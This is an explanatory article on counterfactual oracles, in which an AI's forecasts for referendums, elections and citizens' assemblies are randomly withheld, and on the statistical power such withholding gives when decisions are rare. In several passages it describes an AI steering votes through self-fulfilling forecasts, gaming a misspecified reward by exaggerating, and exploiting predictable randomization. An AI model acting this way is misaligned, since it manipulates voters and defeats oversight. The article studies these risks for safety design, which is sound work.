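# Statistical power of estimates from randomly withheld AI output when collective decisions are rare

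## What is estimated when an AI's output is randomly withheld from a group?

Random withholding is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that forecast or advise on collective decisions, such as referendums, elections and the votes of citizens' assemblies. The group usually sees the AI's output. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees it, and the operator records what the group decides without it. An AI rewarded only for predicting the group's decisions on those occasions gains nothing by steering anyone. Those occasions also show people what the group chooses when the AI plays no part.

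When a group makes few decisions, withholding an AI's output yields few observations. A website with ten million visits a day can withhold a feature from one visit in a thousand and still collect 10,000 observations a day without it. A country that holds four referendums a year can collect at most four observations a year without the AI's help, and only by giving up that help on every referendum.

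Voters already take political questions to AI systems. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with the chatbot. It also cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Such conversations can change minds, at least in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured support, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelics among people who discussed it with an AI. Smithsonian magazine put the average shift at roughly 10 to 14 points. The effect in a real campaign is uncertain because, as Nature Asia (2025) cautioned, the participants knew that the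 AI would try to persuade them. A shift on a support scale is also different from a shift in votes.

Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a tram line, and 48% would vote yes if they saw no forecast. If an AI publishes a forecast of 53% before the vote, some undecided voters conclude that the line will be built anyway, and 53% vote yes. If it forecasts 44%, supporters are discouraged and 44% vote yes. If it forecasts 48%, a few more supporters turn out because they expect a close result, and 50% vote yes. Anyone who grades the AI by comparing its forecast with the result will give full marks to 53% and 44% and mark down 48%, the only forecast that matches how the town would have voted without one. The two accurate forecasts lead to opposite outcomes, so the AI determines whether the line is built when it chooses between them.

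The usual tools for honest forecasting do not help here. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates the standard result that a well-designed score makes honesty the only optimal response, but this result holds only for predictions that do not affect what they predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger arises when more than one answer would come true once announced. The system must then have some rule for picking one, and it could learn to use that rule to influence what happens.

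### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot increase its reward by using the answer to influence readers.

It works as follows. The operator asks about some measurable quantity F, here the share of yes votes, and the AI produces an answer, o. Chance then decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability ε, the withholding rate. If the answer stays visible, the AI receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it produced. If chance hides the answer, an erasure event (E) has occurred: no human ever sees o, the town votes without it, and an automatic system waits for the count and scores the answer against it. The reward is

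R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. With that score, the AI's expected reward comes to

−ε × [Var(F | E) + (o − E(F | E))²]

Var(F | E) is the spread of possible results around their average when nobody has read the answer. The AI cannot change this spread or the average, E(F | E), because an unread answer has no effect on the vote. It can change only the squared term, which is zero when o = E(F | E). The best answer is therefore the expected result when nobody reads it. For the tram line, that is 48%. When the town reads this figure and 50% then vote yes, the forecast is off by two points, but the AI receives no penalty.

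The guarantee holds only if the AI cannot affect the coin or the automatic scorer. The operator must also be able to observe F after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless somebody tests the treatment in the erasure event. Referendums meet this condition because the vote takes place regardless and officials publish the result. Finally, nobody may respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a vote that the second had influenced.

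One coin also has to cover everything the AI produces about the tram vote. Voters may ask the AI many questions during a campaign that lasts for weeks. If each answer had its own coin, the town would vote uninfluenced only when every coin came up "erase". In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong gave the probability of n erasures in a row as εⁿ. With a 5% erasure rate and ten answers, that is about one in ten trillion. Armstrong also expected the people who lived through such a run to behave in a very frustrated way.

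Even when the design works, its answer may mean little to readers because it concerns "another world, that we don't inhabit", as Armstrong himself wrote in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. Heitzig makes this a principal objection, because a person who has read the answer is no longer in the situation it describes. This is a serious defect if the town wants to know how the vote will go, since the published 48% will be wrong whenever publishing it changes the vote. But the answer is what the town needs if it wants to know the uninfluenced outcome, the term used below for what the group would decide if this AI output never reached it.

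### Christiano's counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar arrangement for a different problem, the cost of human supervision. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system flips a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a small probability, "say 0.001%". A human reviews the case and gives a judgment only if it comes up heads, and can take hours if necessary. Whatever the result of the flip, the system predicts what the human would have said if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

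In the tram vote, people always decide, and the AI's output is occasionally withheld. Christiano's loop reverses these roles, so the machine always decides and people occasionally give their judgment. In both, a random set of occasions yields human judgments that the machine's prediction has not shaped, and the machine has to predict what such a judgment would be on every other occasion.

Because the human can take so long, Christiano says, any group could fill the role, even a whole electorate. He calls this extreme case "democracy-in-the-loop" and concedes that "there would be a few practical issues". One is that a group with few decisions to make would rarely be consulted. At a rate of 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times daily. If the only decisions were the four questions a year that an electorate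 votes on, the electorate would wait 25,000 years on average to be consulted for the first time.

The first of Christiano's two reasons for keeping the rate above zero is that overseers need practice. Someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano thinks this requirement is very weak, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and so stay in practice even if each machine rarely needs input. An electorate, however, can practise deciding without the AI only in its own few votes.

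His second reason is training data. A sophisticated AI may need very few direct observations because it can reason from related evidence, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can foresee an objection to dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult the human regularly, though many similar systems can share what they learn. For an electorate, the related evidence would include opinion polls and earlier votes. These become less useful as more of the respondents and voters have read AI output, because the prediction is supposed to exclude that influence.

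### Three quantities

An operator who withholds output at random might want to know the uninfluenced outcome of one particular decision. In an erasure event, when the forecast is withheld, the town observes that outcome by counting the votes. If the town released the forecast, nobody can observe the uninfluenced outcome, because the town cannot repeat the same vote without having read the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for conditional forecasts, between being correct about cases that somebody observes and being correct about counterfactual cases that nobody can observe.

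For a released decision, the town has only the AI's prediction of the uninfluenced outcome. How far to trust it depends on the average accuracy of such predictions, to which each erasure event contributes one score. If the predictions in past erasure events typically missed by 3 points, a prediction of 48% for the tram line means something like 45% to 51%, and the town cannot say whether the line would have passed without the AI. The town can apply the record from withheld decisions to released ones only because output was withheld at random. If an operator withheld output only on dull questions, the average would measure the AI's accuracy on dull questions and might not apply to other decisions. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, makes the same point about machine learning: if the system answers first and cannot predict which cases somebody will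 check afterwards, the checked cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest.

The average influence effect is the average difference between what groups decide with the AI's output and what they decide without it. Analysts estimate it by comparing decisions made when the output was released with those made when it was withheld, so the AI doesn't need to predict anything. If the yes share averages 53% in the first set and 49% in the second, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Because of random assignment, the two sets otherwise differ only by chance, but chance differences can be large when there are few decisions.

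These quantities can differ. An AI may perfectly predict how votes would go without its influence and still shift every vote in which people see its output. If an AI raises the yes share by 5 points in half of all referendums and lowers it by 5 points in the other half, its average effect on the yes share is zero, though it may have reversed many results. Even a precise estimate of the average effect does not show whether the AI changed the result of the tram vote.

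### Incentive and information

The withholding rate affects the AI's incentive very differently from how it affects what anyone learns. An ideal reward-maximizer always gives the answer with the highest expected reward. In the formula above, the rate ε multiplies the expected reward of every possible answer by the same number, so changing it to another nonzero value doesn't change which answer is best. An answer of 48% has a higher expected reward than 53% whether the rate is one half or 0.001%. The incentive vanishes only at a rate of exactly zero, because every answer then earns nothing. If only the incentive mattered, the operator should pick the smallest nonzero rate that the coin can produce and lose almost none of the AI's help.

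That argument may not hold outside the ideal case. Suppose the reward accidentally includes a small bonus for pleasing readers, worth 1 unit whenever the town reads an answer that is 5 points too high. In an erasure event, the same exaggeration incurs a penalty of 25 units of squared error. At a 10% erasure rate, the expected penalty is 2.5 and the expected gain is 0.9, so the honest answer earns more reward. At a 1% rate, the expected penalty is 0.25 and the expected gain is 0.99, so the exaggeration earns more.

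Even in the ideal case, the amount of information grows with the number of erasure events. N decisions produce ε × N such events on average, and each yields one observation of an outcome that the AI's output did not influence. Both the people in charge and the learning algorithm learn from these observations. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network on the profits of fictional companies, it received feedback only in erasure events. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an erasure in machine learning terms as the random selection of an episode for training. The post also warns that training may fail to produce a system that pursues the intended goal, and that a system may perform very badly while it adjusts to new conditions. A real system is therefore not an ideal maximizer from the start. Under this scheme, it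 learns to predict uninfluenced outcomes from erasure events, so the incentive shapes its behavior through the information those events provide.

Several researchers have looked for ways to create the same incentive without withholding any output. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, has the AI use a planning model in which every answer is erased before anyone reads it, even though people actually read them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event, assuming that the answer has no influence on reality. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, train a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its released answers never act as a reward signal.

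If these designs work, they remove the motive to manipulate without withholding any help, but they produce no record of what groups decide without the output. Holtman acknowledges that the system must predict how people respond to a blank screen, although blank screens never occur in the data it learns from. He interprets real erasure events as exploration that supplies the missing data, and suggests that occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question might partly substitute for them. Heitzig leaves a similar problem open for his own method, since "only the report actually made ever gets labelled by an outcome". Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. The main reason to withhold real output from real voters is therefore to learn what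 groups decide without it, and the strength of that reason depends on how much can be learned from a handful of erasure events.

### Standard error, power and minimum detectable effect

Suppose analysts estimate the average influence effect on the yes share by comparing a few local referendums where the AI's output was withheld with many where it was released. Even if the AI had no influence, the two averages would differ somewhat because towns and questions differ. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. In this example, it is 4 percentage points.

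By convention, analysts report an effect only when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means 7.8 points. If the AI had no influence, an estimate that large would occur only about one time in twenty. If the true effect is 5 points, enough to move the tram line from 48% to 53%, the estimates will scatter around 5 and most will be below 7.8. The study's statistical power, its probability of detecting an effect of this size, is about 24%. About three times in four, the analysts would find nothing to report about an AI that was deciding close votes. When they did report an effect in the right direction, their estimate would be at least 50% larger than the true effect, because they wouldn't report an estimate below 7.8 points.

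The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. At that power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 4 points, it is a little over 11 points, enough to move a proposal from 45% to 56%. Halving the standard error to 2 points would lower the minimum detectable effect to 5.6 points and raise the power to detect a 5-point effect to about 71%.

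## How does precision depend on how often the output is withheld?

Suppose a region expects to hold N local referendums. Before each one, the operator independently withholds the AI's forecast with probability ε. The simplest calculation assumes that no result affects another and that nothing known beforehand indicates that some votes are likelier to pass than others. Real referendums meet these assumptions only roughly.

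The number of withheld votes, K, follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Its average is N × ε. With 100 votes and a 10% rate, the operator can expect 10 erasure events and will get between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. The chance of getting none is

(1 − ε)^N

because every coin has to come up "release". For ten votes at a 10% rate, this is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. A region that withheld a tenth of its forecasts over ten votes would have about one chance in three of learning nothing.

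Each erasure event reveals one uninfluenced outcome. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yes share, roughly how far a typical result lies from the average. The mean of K uninfluenced outcomes has a variance of σ²/K and a standard error of σ/√K, so halving the standard error takes four times as many erasures. If σ is 6 percentage points, one erasure gives a standard error of 6 points, four give 3 points and 36 give 1 point.

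The average influence effect is harder to estimate because it is a difference between two averages, and both contain error. The variances add up to

σ²/K + σ²/(N − K)

If K is close to its expected value, N × ε, this simplifies to

σ² / [N × ε × (1 − ε)]

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the square root of that variance, or

2.8 × σ / √[N × ε × (1 − ε)]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the reporting threshold in standard errors, and 0.84, the margin needed for 80% of estimates to reach that threshold. *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives the same rule using the sizes of the two groups. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, gives it using the share of units in each group.

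The table below applies these formulas with σ set at 6 points, a value chosen only for illustration. If σ were 12 points, every figure in the last two columns would double.

| Decisions (N) | Withholding rate (ε) | Expected erasures | Chance of no erasure | Standard error of the influence effect (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 19.1 | 53.4 |
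| 10 | 10% | 1 | 35% | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | practically 0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | practically 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The formula gives the standard error of 4 points in the earlier example when the output is withheld from 10% of 25 votes. With 10,000 decisions, an operator can withhold 1% of the output and still detect an effect of under 2 points. With ten decisions, an operator who withholds half of the output cannot reliably detect an effect smaller than 10 points, twice the shift that got the tram line approved.

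Ten votes at a 10% withholding rate and 100 votes at a 1% rate give almost the same precision, because in both cases the output is withheld from one vote on average. In *Inference with few treated units*, a survey of statistical methods, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) make the general point that the difficulty comes from a small number of treated units, not a small share. Here the treated units are the votes for which the output is withheld.

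Once the operator has released many forecasts, releasing more barely improves precision. With 10 withheld votes and 90 released ones, the withheld group contributes 3.6 to the variance and the released group 0.4. Adding another 90 released votes would lower the standard error from 2.0 to 1.95 points, while adding 10 withheld votes instead would lower it to about 1.5. For a fixed number of votes, the error is smallest when the operator withholds half of the forecasts because, as J-PAL explains, an extra unit reduces the error more when it joins the smaller group.

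The same formula gives the number of votes needed to detect an average influence of 2 points: about 282 at a withholding rate of 50%, 784 at 10% and 7,100 at 1%. At four votes a year, the region would need about 70, 196 and nearly 1,800 years. The number of votes without a forecast changes much less, falling from 141 at the 50% rate to 78 at 10% and 71 at 1%. No rate can bring it below 71, because that many withheld forecasts are needed even when the average for votes with a forecast is known perfectly. Cutting the rate from 50% to 10% therefore means withholding 63 fewer forecasts but waiting 126 more years, and cutting it further to 1% adds nearly 1,600 years while withholding only seven fewer.

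### Samples of one, two or three

The formulas assume large samples, and the top rows of the table overstate the precision. The first row gives a minimum detectable effect of 53 points, which is impossible for a town that starts at 48%, and nine times out of ten there would be no erasure and so no estimate. The 17.7 points in the second row assume exactly one erasure. With ten independent 10% chances of erasure, the operator gets exactly one 39% of the time, none 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

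The formulas also treat σ as known, but analysts usually have to estimate it from the same few votes. To account for this added uncertainty, J-PAL takes its multipliers from Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution. With five withheld votes and five released ones, this raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.2 and the minimum detectable effect from 10.6 to about 12 points.

A standard method estimates the spread of each group from its own members, which is sensible when both groups are large but can go badly wrong when very few votes are withheld. A single withheld vote has no spread around its own average, so this method puts its contribution to the error at zero, although it is the source of nearly all the error. Alvarez and colleagues simulated this by drawing 100 untreated outcomes and between one and five treated ones from the same bell curve, so that the treatment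 had no effect. They then applied a test that is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two, 22% with three, 16% with four and 15% with five. An analyst who had one withheld referendum, 100 released ones and ordinary software would probably conclude that the AI swayed votes even if it had no effect.

One remedy is to assume that withheld and released votes vary equally and to estimate σ from all of them. In the simulation, where that assumption was true, this made the false alarm rate approximately correct even with a single treated unit. The assumption is doubtful for an AI that influences votes. If its forecasts drew towns toward similar results, released votes might have a spread of only 3 points while withheld votes kept a spread of 6. If the forecasts left the average yes share unchanged, an analyst who applied the 3-point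 figure to one withheld vote would then raise a false alarm about one time in three.

#### The limit of a randomization test

Analysts can avoid estimating σ by using randomization inference, which relies on the coin tosses that decided when to withhold the forecast. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, explains the method. It starts from the hypothesis that every referendum would have had the same result whether or not voters saw the forecast. If this is true, analysts know what they would have observed if the coin had picked other referendums. They recompute the difference in results between referendums with the forecast withheld and those with it released for every possible selection. The p-value is the share of selections that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

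EGAP works through an example with seven units, two of them treated. The observed difference was 6.5. Of the 21 ways to choose two units from seven, 8 give a difference at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.38. A conventional t-test on the same data gives 0.54. The two methods can differ in samples this small, but they agree closely when there are more than about 100 units and the outcomes are fairly symmetrical.

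The test is valid even with one treated unit, but it cannot then give strong evidence. The selection that really happened is always one of the possibilities, so with K votes withheld out of N, the p-value cannot be lower than

1 / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K votes from N. If the operator withholds one forecast in ten, the limit is 0.1. The town that voted without a forecast could have the lowest yes share of the ten by 30 points, and the result would still miss the conventional threshold of 0.05. Withholding two of ten lowers the limit to 1 in 45, or 0.02. The limit soon stops mattering as samples grow. When half the units are treated, *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* puts the number of possible selections at 252 for 10 units and about 10²⁹ for 100.

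If the AI's output is withheld for only one vote, the region needs at least 20 votes for a one-sided p-value of 0.05 to be possible. With 20 votes, that vote must have the most extreme result. If σ is 6 points, the AI's influence would have to be about 17 points for this to happen 80% of the time.

Repeated votes by one electorate raise a further difficulty because earlier experience may affect later votes. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed a randomization test for experiments on a single unit over time. Their data came from a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to human traders or algorithms for a year. In their framework, the result at each step can depend on every treatment up to that point, so an electorate's third referendum has eight possible results, one for each sequence of released and withheld forecasts. Three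 votes have 14 possible results in total, of which only three can be observed.

Bojinov and Shephard show that the test remains exact even if the results are not independent, provided that the assignment does not depend on future results. However, they estimate only the effect of releasing today's forecast to an electorate with this particular history. If voters read nine forecasts and the operator withholds the tenth, the tenth vote shows what people decide without that forecast after reading the other nine, not what they would decide if the AI had never existed.

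#### Three correct predictions

Erasure events also test the AI's predictions of uninfluenced outcomes, and here a perfect record can mislead. Suppose the operator has withheld three forecasts, and each time the AI correctly predicted which side would win. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, dealt with the same problem in medicine, where a few patients take a new treatment and none suffers harm. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

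1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three cases, the limit is 63%. An AI that picked the wrong winner 63% of the time would still get all three right about one time in twenty. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases would give 100%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30.

To bring the limit below 10%, the AI would need 29 correct predictions and no mistakes. Collecting them would take about 72 years at a 10% withholding rate and four votes a year. Carter and Woolson accept a looser standard when the purpose is only to rule out poor candidates. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. They calculate that if seven patients receive an added therapy and none lose hearing, one can conclude with 90% confidence that the therapy brings the rate below 31%. An operator could use a similar rule to reject a bad forecasting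 system early, but not to certify a good one.

The typical size of the AI's errors is just as uncertain. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and those measured in three erasures have a typical size of 3 points, the true typical size could be anywhere from 1.7 to 11 points. With 30 erasures, the range would shrink to 2.4–4 points. So after three erasures, the operator cannot justify reading a forecast of 48% as "45% to 51%".

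### Separate coin flips or a fixed number

The risk of an empty sample comes from randomizing each vote separately. The operator could instead withhold exactly one forecast in every ten, choosing which one at random. *Comparing Two Treatments*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses an example with two units and two treatments to justify fixing how many units receive each treatment. An experiment that gave both units the same treatment would provide very little information, so the design should rule it out.

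Fixing the number of erasures removes the 35% chance of having none, but it matters much less in larger samples. With 100 votes and a 10% erasure rate, letting the number vary makes the variance of the mean uninfluenced outcome only about a tenth larger on average than with exactly ten erasures. Fixing the number therefore helps most when there are few votes, which is also when it most weakens the incentive.

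The damage occurs because people can work out the remaining odds by counting. Once the operator has withheld the one forecast in a block of ten, everyone knows that the rest will be released. On average, this leaves 4.5 votes out of ten in which the withholding rate is zero and the AI has no reason to be honest. If the first nine forecasts are all released, the tenth is certain to be withheld, and campaigners can prepare for it. An official who wanted to keep the AI out of the tram vote could schedule that vote tenth, and the votes with withheld forecasts would then no longer resemble the votes with released ones.

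Christiano's guarantee about randomly checked cases also fails once the learner can predict which cases will be checked. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he adds that researchers would probably never need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training data. That is reasonable for ordinary training data, where nobody has a stake in the draw, but many voters would have one, and a capable AI might also exploit any pattern in it.

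The operator can reduce the chance of an empty sample while keeping every draw uncertain. The simplest way is to raise the rate. At 26%, the chance of no erasure in ten votes falls to 5%. The operator could also start at 10% and raise the rate by 5 points after each release, up to 40%. The chance of ten releases in a row would then be under 3%. Bojinov and Shephard allow the probability of treatment to depend on what has happened so far, so analysts who knew the rule could still run an exact test. The region would lose more forecasts, though, and the AI's incentive would be weaker on votes with a low rate if its reward included the kind of accidental bonus for pleasing readers described earlier.

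### Learning from erasure events

A counterfactual oracle that learns while in use faces the same shortage of data as the analysts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained theirs, the small network mentioned earlier, on 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so company 20 made 6. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of the unseen-prediction profit plus 60% of the prediction. If the oracle predicted 6 for company 20, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and an oracle that learned from public results could have settled on it.

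The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and predicted a company's profit from the company's identity. Its error fell to zero in cases where nobody saw the prediction. The error remained in public cases because seeing the prediction changed the outcome. For example, the network correctly predicted an uninfluenced profit of 6 for a company that then made 7.8. The experiment confirmed that the design leads a learning system to predict the uninfluenced outcome, at least when outcomes follow a fixed rule.

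Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted this progress against the number of erased episodes, the only ones that gave the network feedback, and marked the curves every 500 episodes. At a 1% withholding rate, 500 erasures would take about 50,000 questions. At a 10% rate and four referendums a year, they would take 1,250 years. The task also had no chance variation, so a system that memorized the answers would need only one erasure per company. If the companies came up at random, it would still need about 100 erasures to cover all 26.

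Critics of the design have argued that a very small withholding rate, ε, makes it risky as well as slow. An untrained system gives poor answers, and people would read almost all of them, or about 99 of the first 100 at a 1% rate. If the system might produce a harmful message by accident at this stage, a low enough rate could make that accident as likely as the system learning something useful.

The critics also object to the reward of zero in unerased episodes. An ideal maximizer can ignore this reward because it is the same for every answer, but a system that learns from its own record of rewards may not. Suppose the AI gives honest forecasts for ten votes and inflates its forecasts by 5 points for ten others. The operator happens to erase one honest forecast and none of the inflated ones. The erased forecast scores −36 because the result was 6 points away, so the honest forecasts have an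 average reward of −3.6 and the inflated ones an average of 0. Inflation looks better only because no inflated forecast was checked against a result. Such accidents can dominate the record for longer when the erasure rate is lower.

The remedy is for the system to make no update after unerased episodes. The inflated forecasts in the example would then have no score instead of a perfect one. The company experiment already worked this way, although the formal definition of the reward includes the zeros. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* builds the same remedy into the design by replacing rewards with supervised learning. The system updates only in the selected episodes, by comparing its prediction with the recorded result.

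*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) goes further and removes the reward function. Its oracle receives the history of past predictions and results, with a special marker at each erasure, and predicts the next result as if the marker were present. Released votes can then stay in the history as evidence of how the town tends to vote. The operator can also request predictions with and without the marker and use the difference to estimate how far the forecast will move the vote. This gives a separate estimate for the tram line, which a comparison of averages cannot provide. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the system has learned what happens when the marker is present, and three erasures give it little to learn from.

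Skipping episodes prevents the false lessons but does not give the system more accurate ones to learn from, so defenders of the design propose training it beforehand and using later erasures to correct it as conditions change. A region could start with its referendums from before the AI existed, whose outcomes the AI could not have influenced. The first public forecasts would then already be competent, which would solve most of the problem of the untrained system. But *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* notes that data collected in advance becomes less relevant over time and may contain accidental patterns that do not hold later. Critics reply that if the erasures contribute little after the initial training, the scheme is just ordinary training followed by ordinary use.

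Suppose the system's predictions of uninfluenced outcomes have drifted 2 points too high on average since its initial training. If individual errors typically differ from that average by 6 points, the operator needs about 71 erasures for an 80% chance of detecting the drift. With four votes a year and a 10% chance of erasure at each, that would take nearly 180 years. If good initial training reduced the typical difference to 3 points, 18 erasures would be enough, which would take about 45 years.

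## How many elections and assemblies are there to learn from?

The examples so far assumed four votes a year, which few countries come near. More than 3,000 national referendums have taken place worldwide since 1791, according to *World of Referendums 2025 edition*, a report from the Swiss democracy research center ZDA. Switzerland held about 700 of them, or three a year on average. Its cantons (states) have held about 7,000 more since 1970.

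Swiss voters often answer several questions on the same day. The Swiss government's *Past votes* page lists 330 voting days since 1848, just under two a year. The ballot on 8 March 2026 included initiatives on cash, the broadcasting fee and a climate fund, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's notice *Votes and Elections* (2026). If an AI's advice on the broadcasting fee brought extra voters to the polls, they would vote on the climate fund too. An operator worried about this would have to make one random decision about withholding advice for the whole day, which allows about two such decisions a year rather than one for each question.

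General elections are rarer. The United States elects a president once every four years. If 200 countries each held a national election that often, there would be about 50 a year worldwide.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a question and recommend a policy, have become more common. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes between 1979 and 2023 in 28 OECD member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies. Of these, 148 were new in 2021–2023, and only 45 of those were national. The total depends on what qualifies as an assembly. The OECD's highest annual count is 62 across all 28 countries, in 2021. *2025 review* (2026), which summarizes a German report with a broader definition, counts 76 in Germany alone in 2022 and 58 in 2025.

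The table below converts these counts to waiting times. Its last column uses the earlier result that, at a 10% withholding rate, analysts need about 784 decisions to detect an average influence of 2 points if results typically vary by 6 points.

| Decisions | Number per year | Average wait for one erasure at 10% | Average wait at 0.001% | Time to detect a 2-point influence at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
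| US presidential elections | 0.25 | 40 years | 400,000 years | 3,100 years |
| Swiss federal voting days | 1.9 | 5 years | 54,000 years | 420 years |
| Swiss federal referendums | 3 | 3 years | 33,000 years | 260 years |
| National referendums worldwide | 13 | 9 months | 7,700 years | 60 years |
| National assemblies, OECD countries | 15 | 8 months | 6,700 years | 52 years |
| All assemblies, OECD countries | 49 | 2 months | 2,000 years | 16 years |
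| National elections worldwide (rough guess) | 50 | 2 months | 2,000 years | 16 years |
| Swiss cantonal referendums | 127 | 4 weeks | 800 years | 6 years |

The referendum counts are long-run averages, and the current pace may be faster. The 0.001% column uses Christiano's rate.

Waits would vary widely around these averages. With one election every four years and a 10% rate, the first erasure has a roughly even chance of coming within 28 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 88. Someone who voted in 17 presidential elections would have about a one-in-six chance of never voting in one without the AI's output.

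The shorter waits depend on combining many electorates. One operator would have to control the AI's output in dozens of countries or in every Swiss canton, and the decisions would have to be similar enough to analyze together.

### Judging forecasters from a few elections

Political scientists face the same shortage when they judge published election forecasts. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many presidential elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% probability of calling more elections correctly than someone who picks winners by flipping a coin. They made three generous assumptions: the forecaster's chance of being right never changes, the coin-flipper knows nothing about the forecasts, and elections are independent.

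FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls into forecasts, had picked three of the previous four winners. After one election, a forecaster with the same 75% success rate has a 37.5% chance of leading a coin-flipper, a 12.5% chance of trailing, and a 50% chance of being tied. The chance of leading reaches 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years if every presidential election counts | Years at a 10% withholding rate | Years at 10% with three referendums a year |
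|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 | 240 | 20 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 | 480 | 40 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 | 960 | 80 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 | 2,600 | 217 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 | 22,360 | 1,863 |

The last two columns extend the calculation to an AI's predictions of uninfluenced outcomes, which an operator can check only in erasure events. At a 10% erasure rate, the operator can check predictions for one election in ten, so each wait is ten times as long.

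It takes longer still to tell two good forecasters apart. In a second calculation, the favorite has an 89% chance of winning every election, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden just before the 2020 vote. One forecaster always says 89% and a rival always says 85%. With squared error as the score, the first does better only if the favorite wins more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The true rate is only two points above that, so luck can easily push the observed rate below it. The better forecaster needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, for a 95% chance of having the better record. At a 10% withholding rate, it would take nearly 26,000 years. Seven elections are enough if the rival always says 50%.

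Grimmer and colleagues report the same waits for absolute error, but their formula gives a different answer. On that measure, the 89% forecaster beats the 85% one whenever the favorite wins more than half the time, so three elections would be enough. This shorter wait is not useful, however, because absolute error is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities, and a forecaster who always gave the favorite a 100% chance would usually beat them both.

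A presidential election also produces a result in every state, but these results help most with questions about states. Grimmer and colleagues simulated 4,000 years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, and measured how long the model, which was perfect by construction, took to outperform its rivals. Scored on its probabilities for individual states, it took 68 years to outperform a forecast called The Cycle and 84 years to outperform *The Economist*'s. Scored on the absolute error of its predicted electoral votes, it took 2,612 years for the first and more than 4,000 for the second. Real comparisons would take longer because the simulated electorate never changed.

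### Vote shares, odds and gross errors

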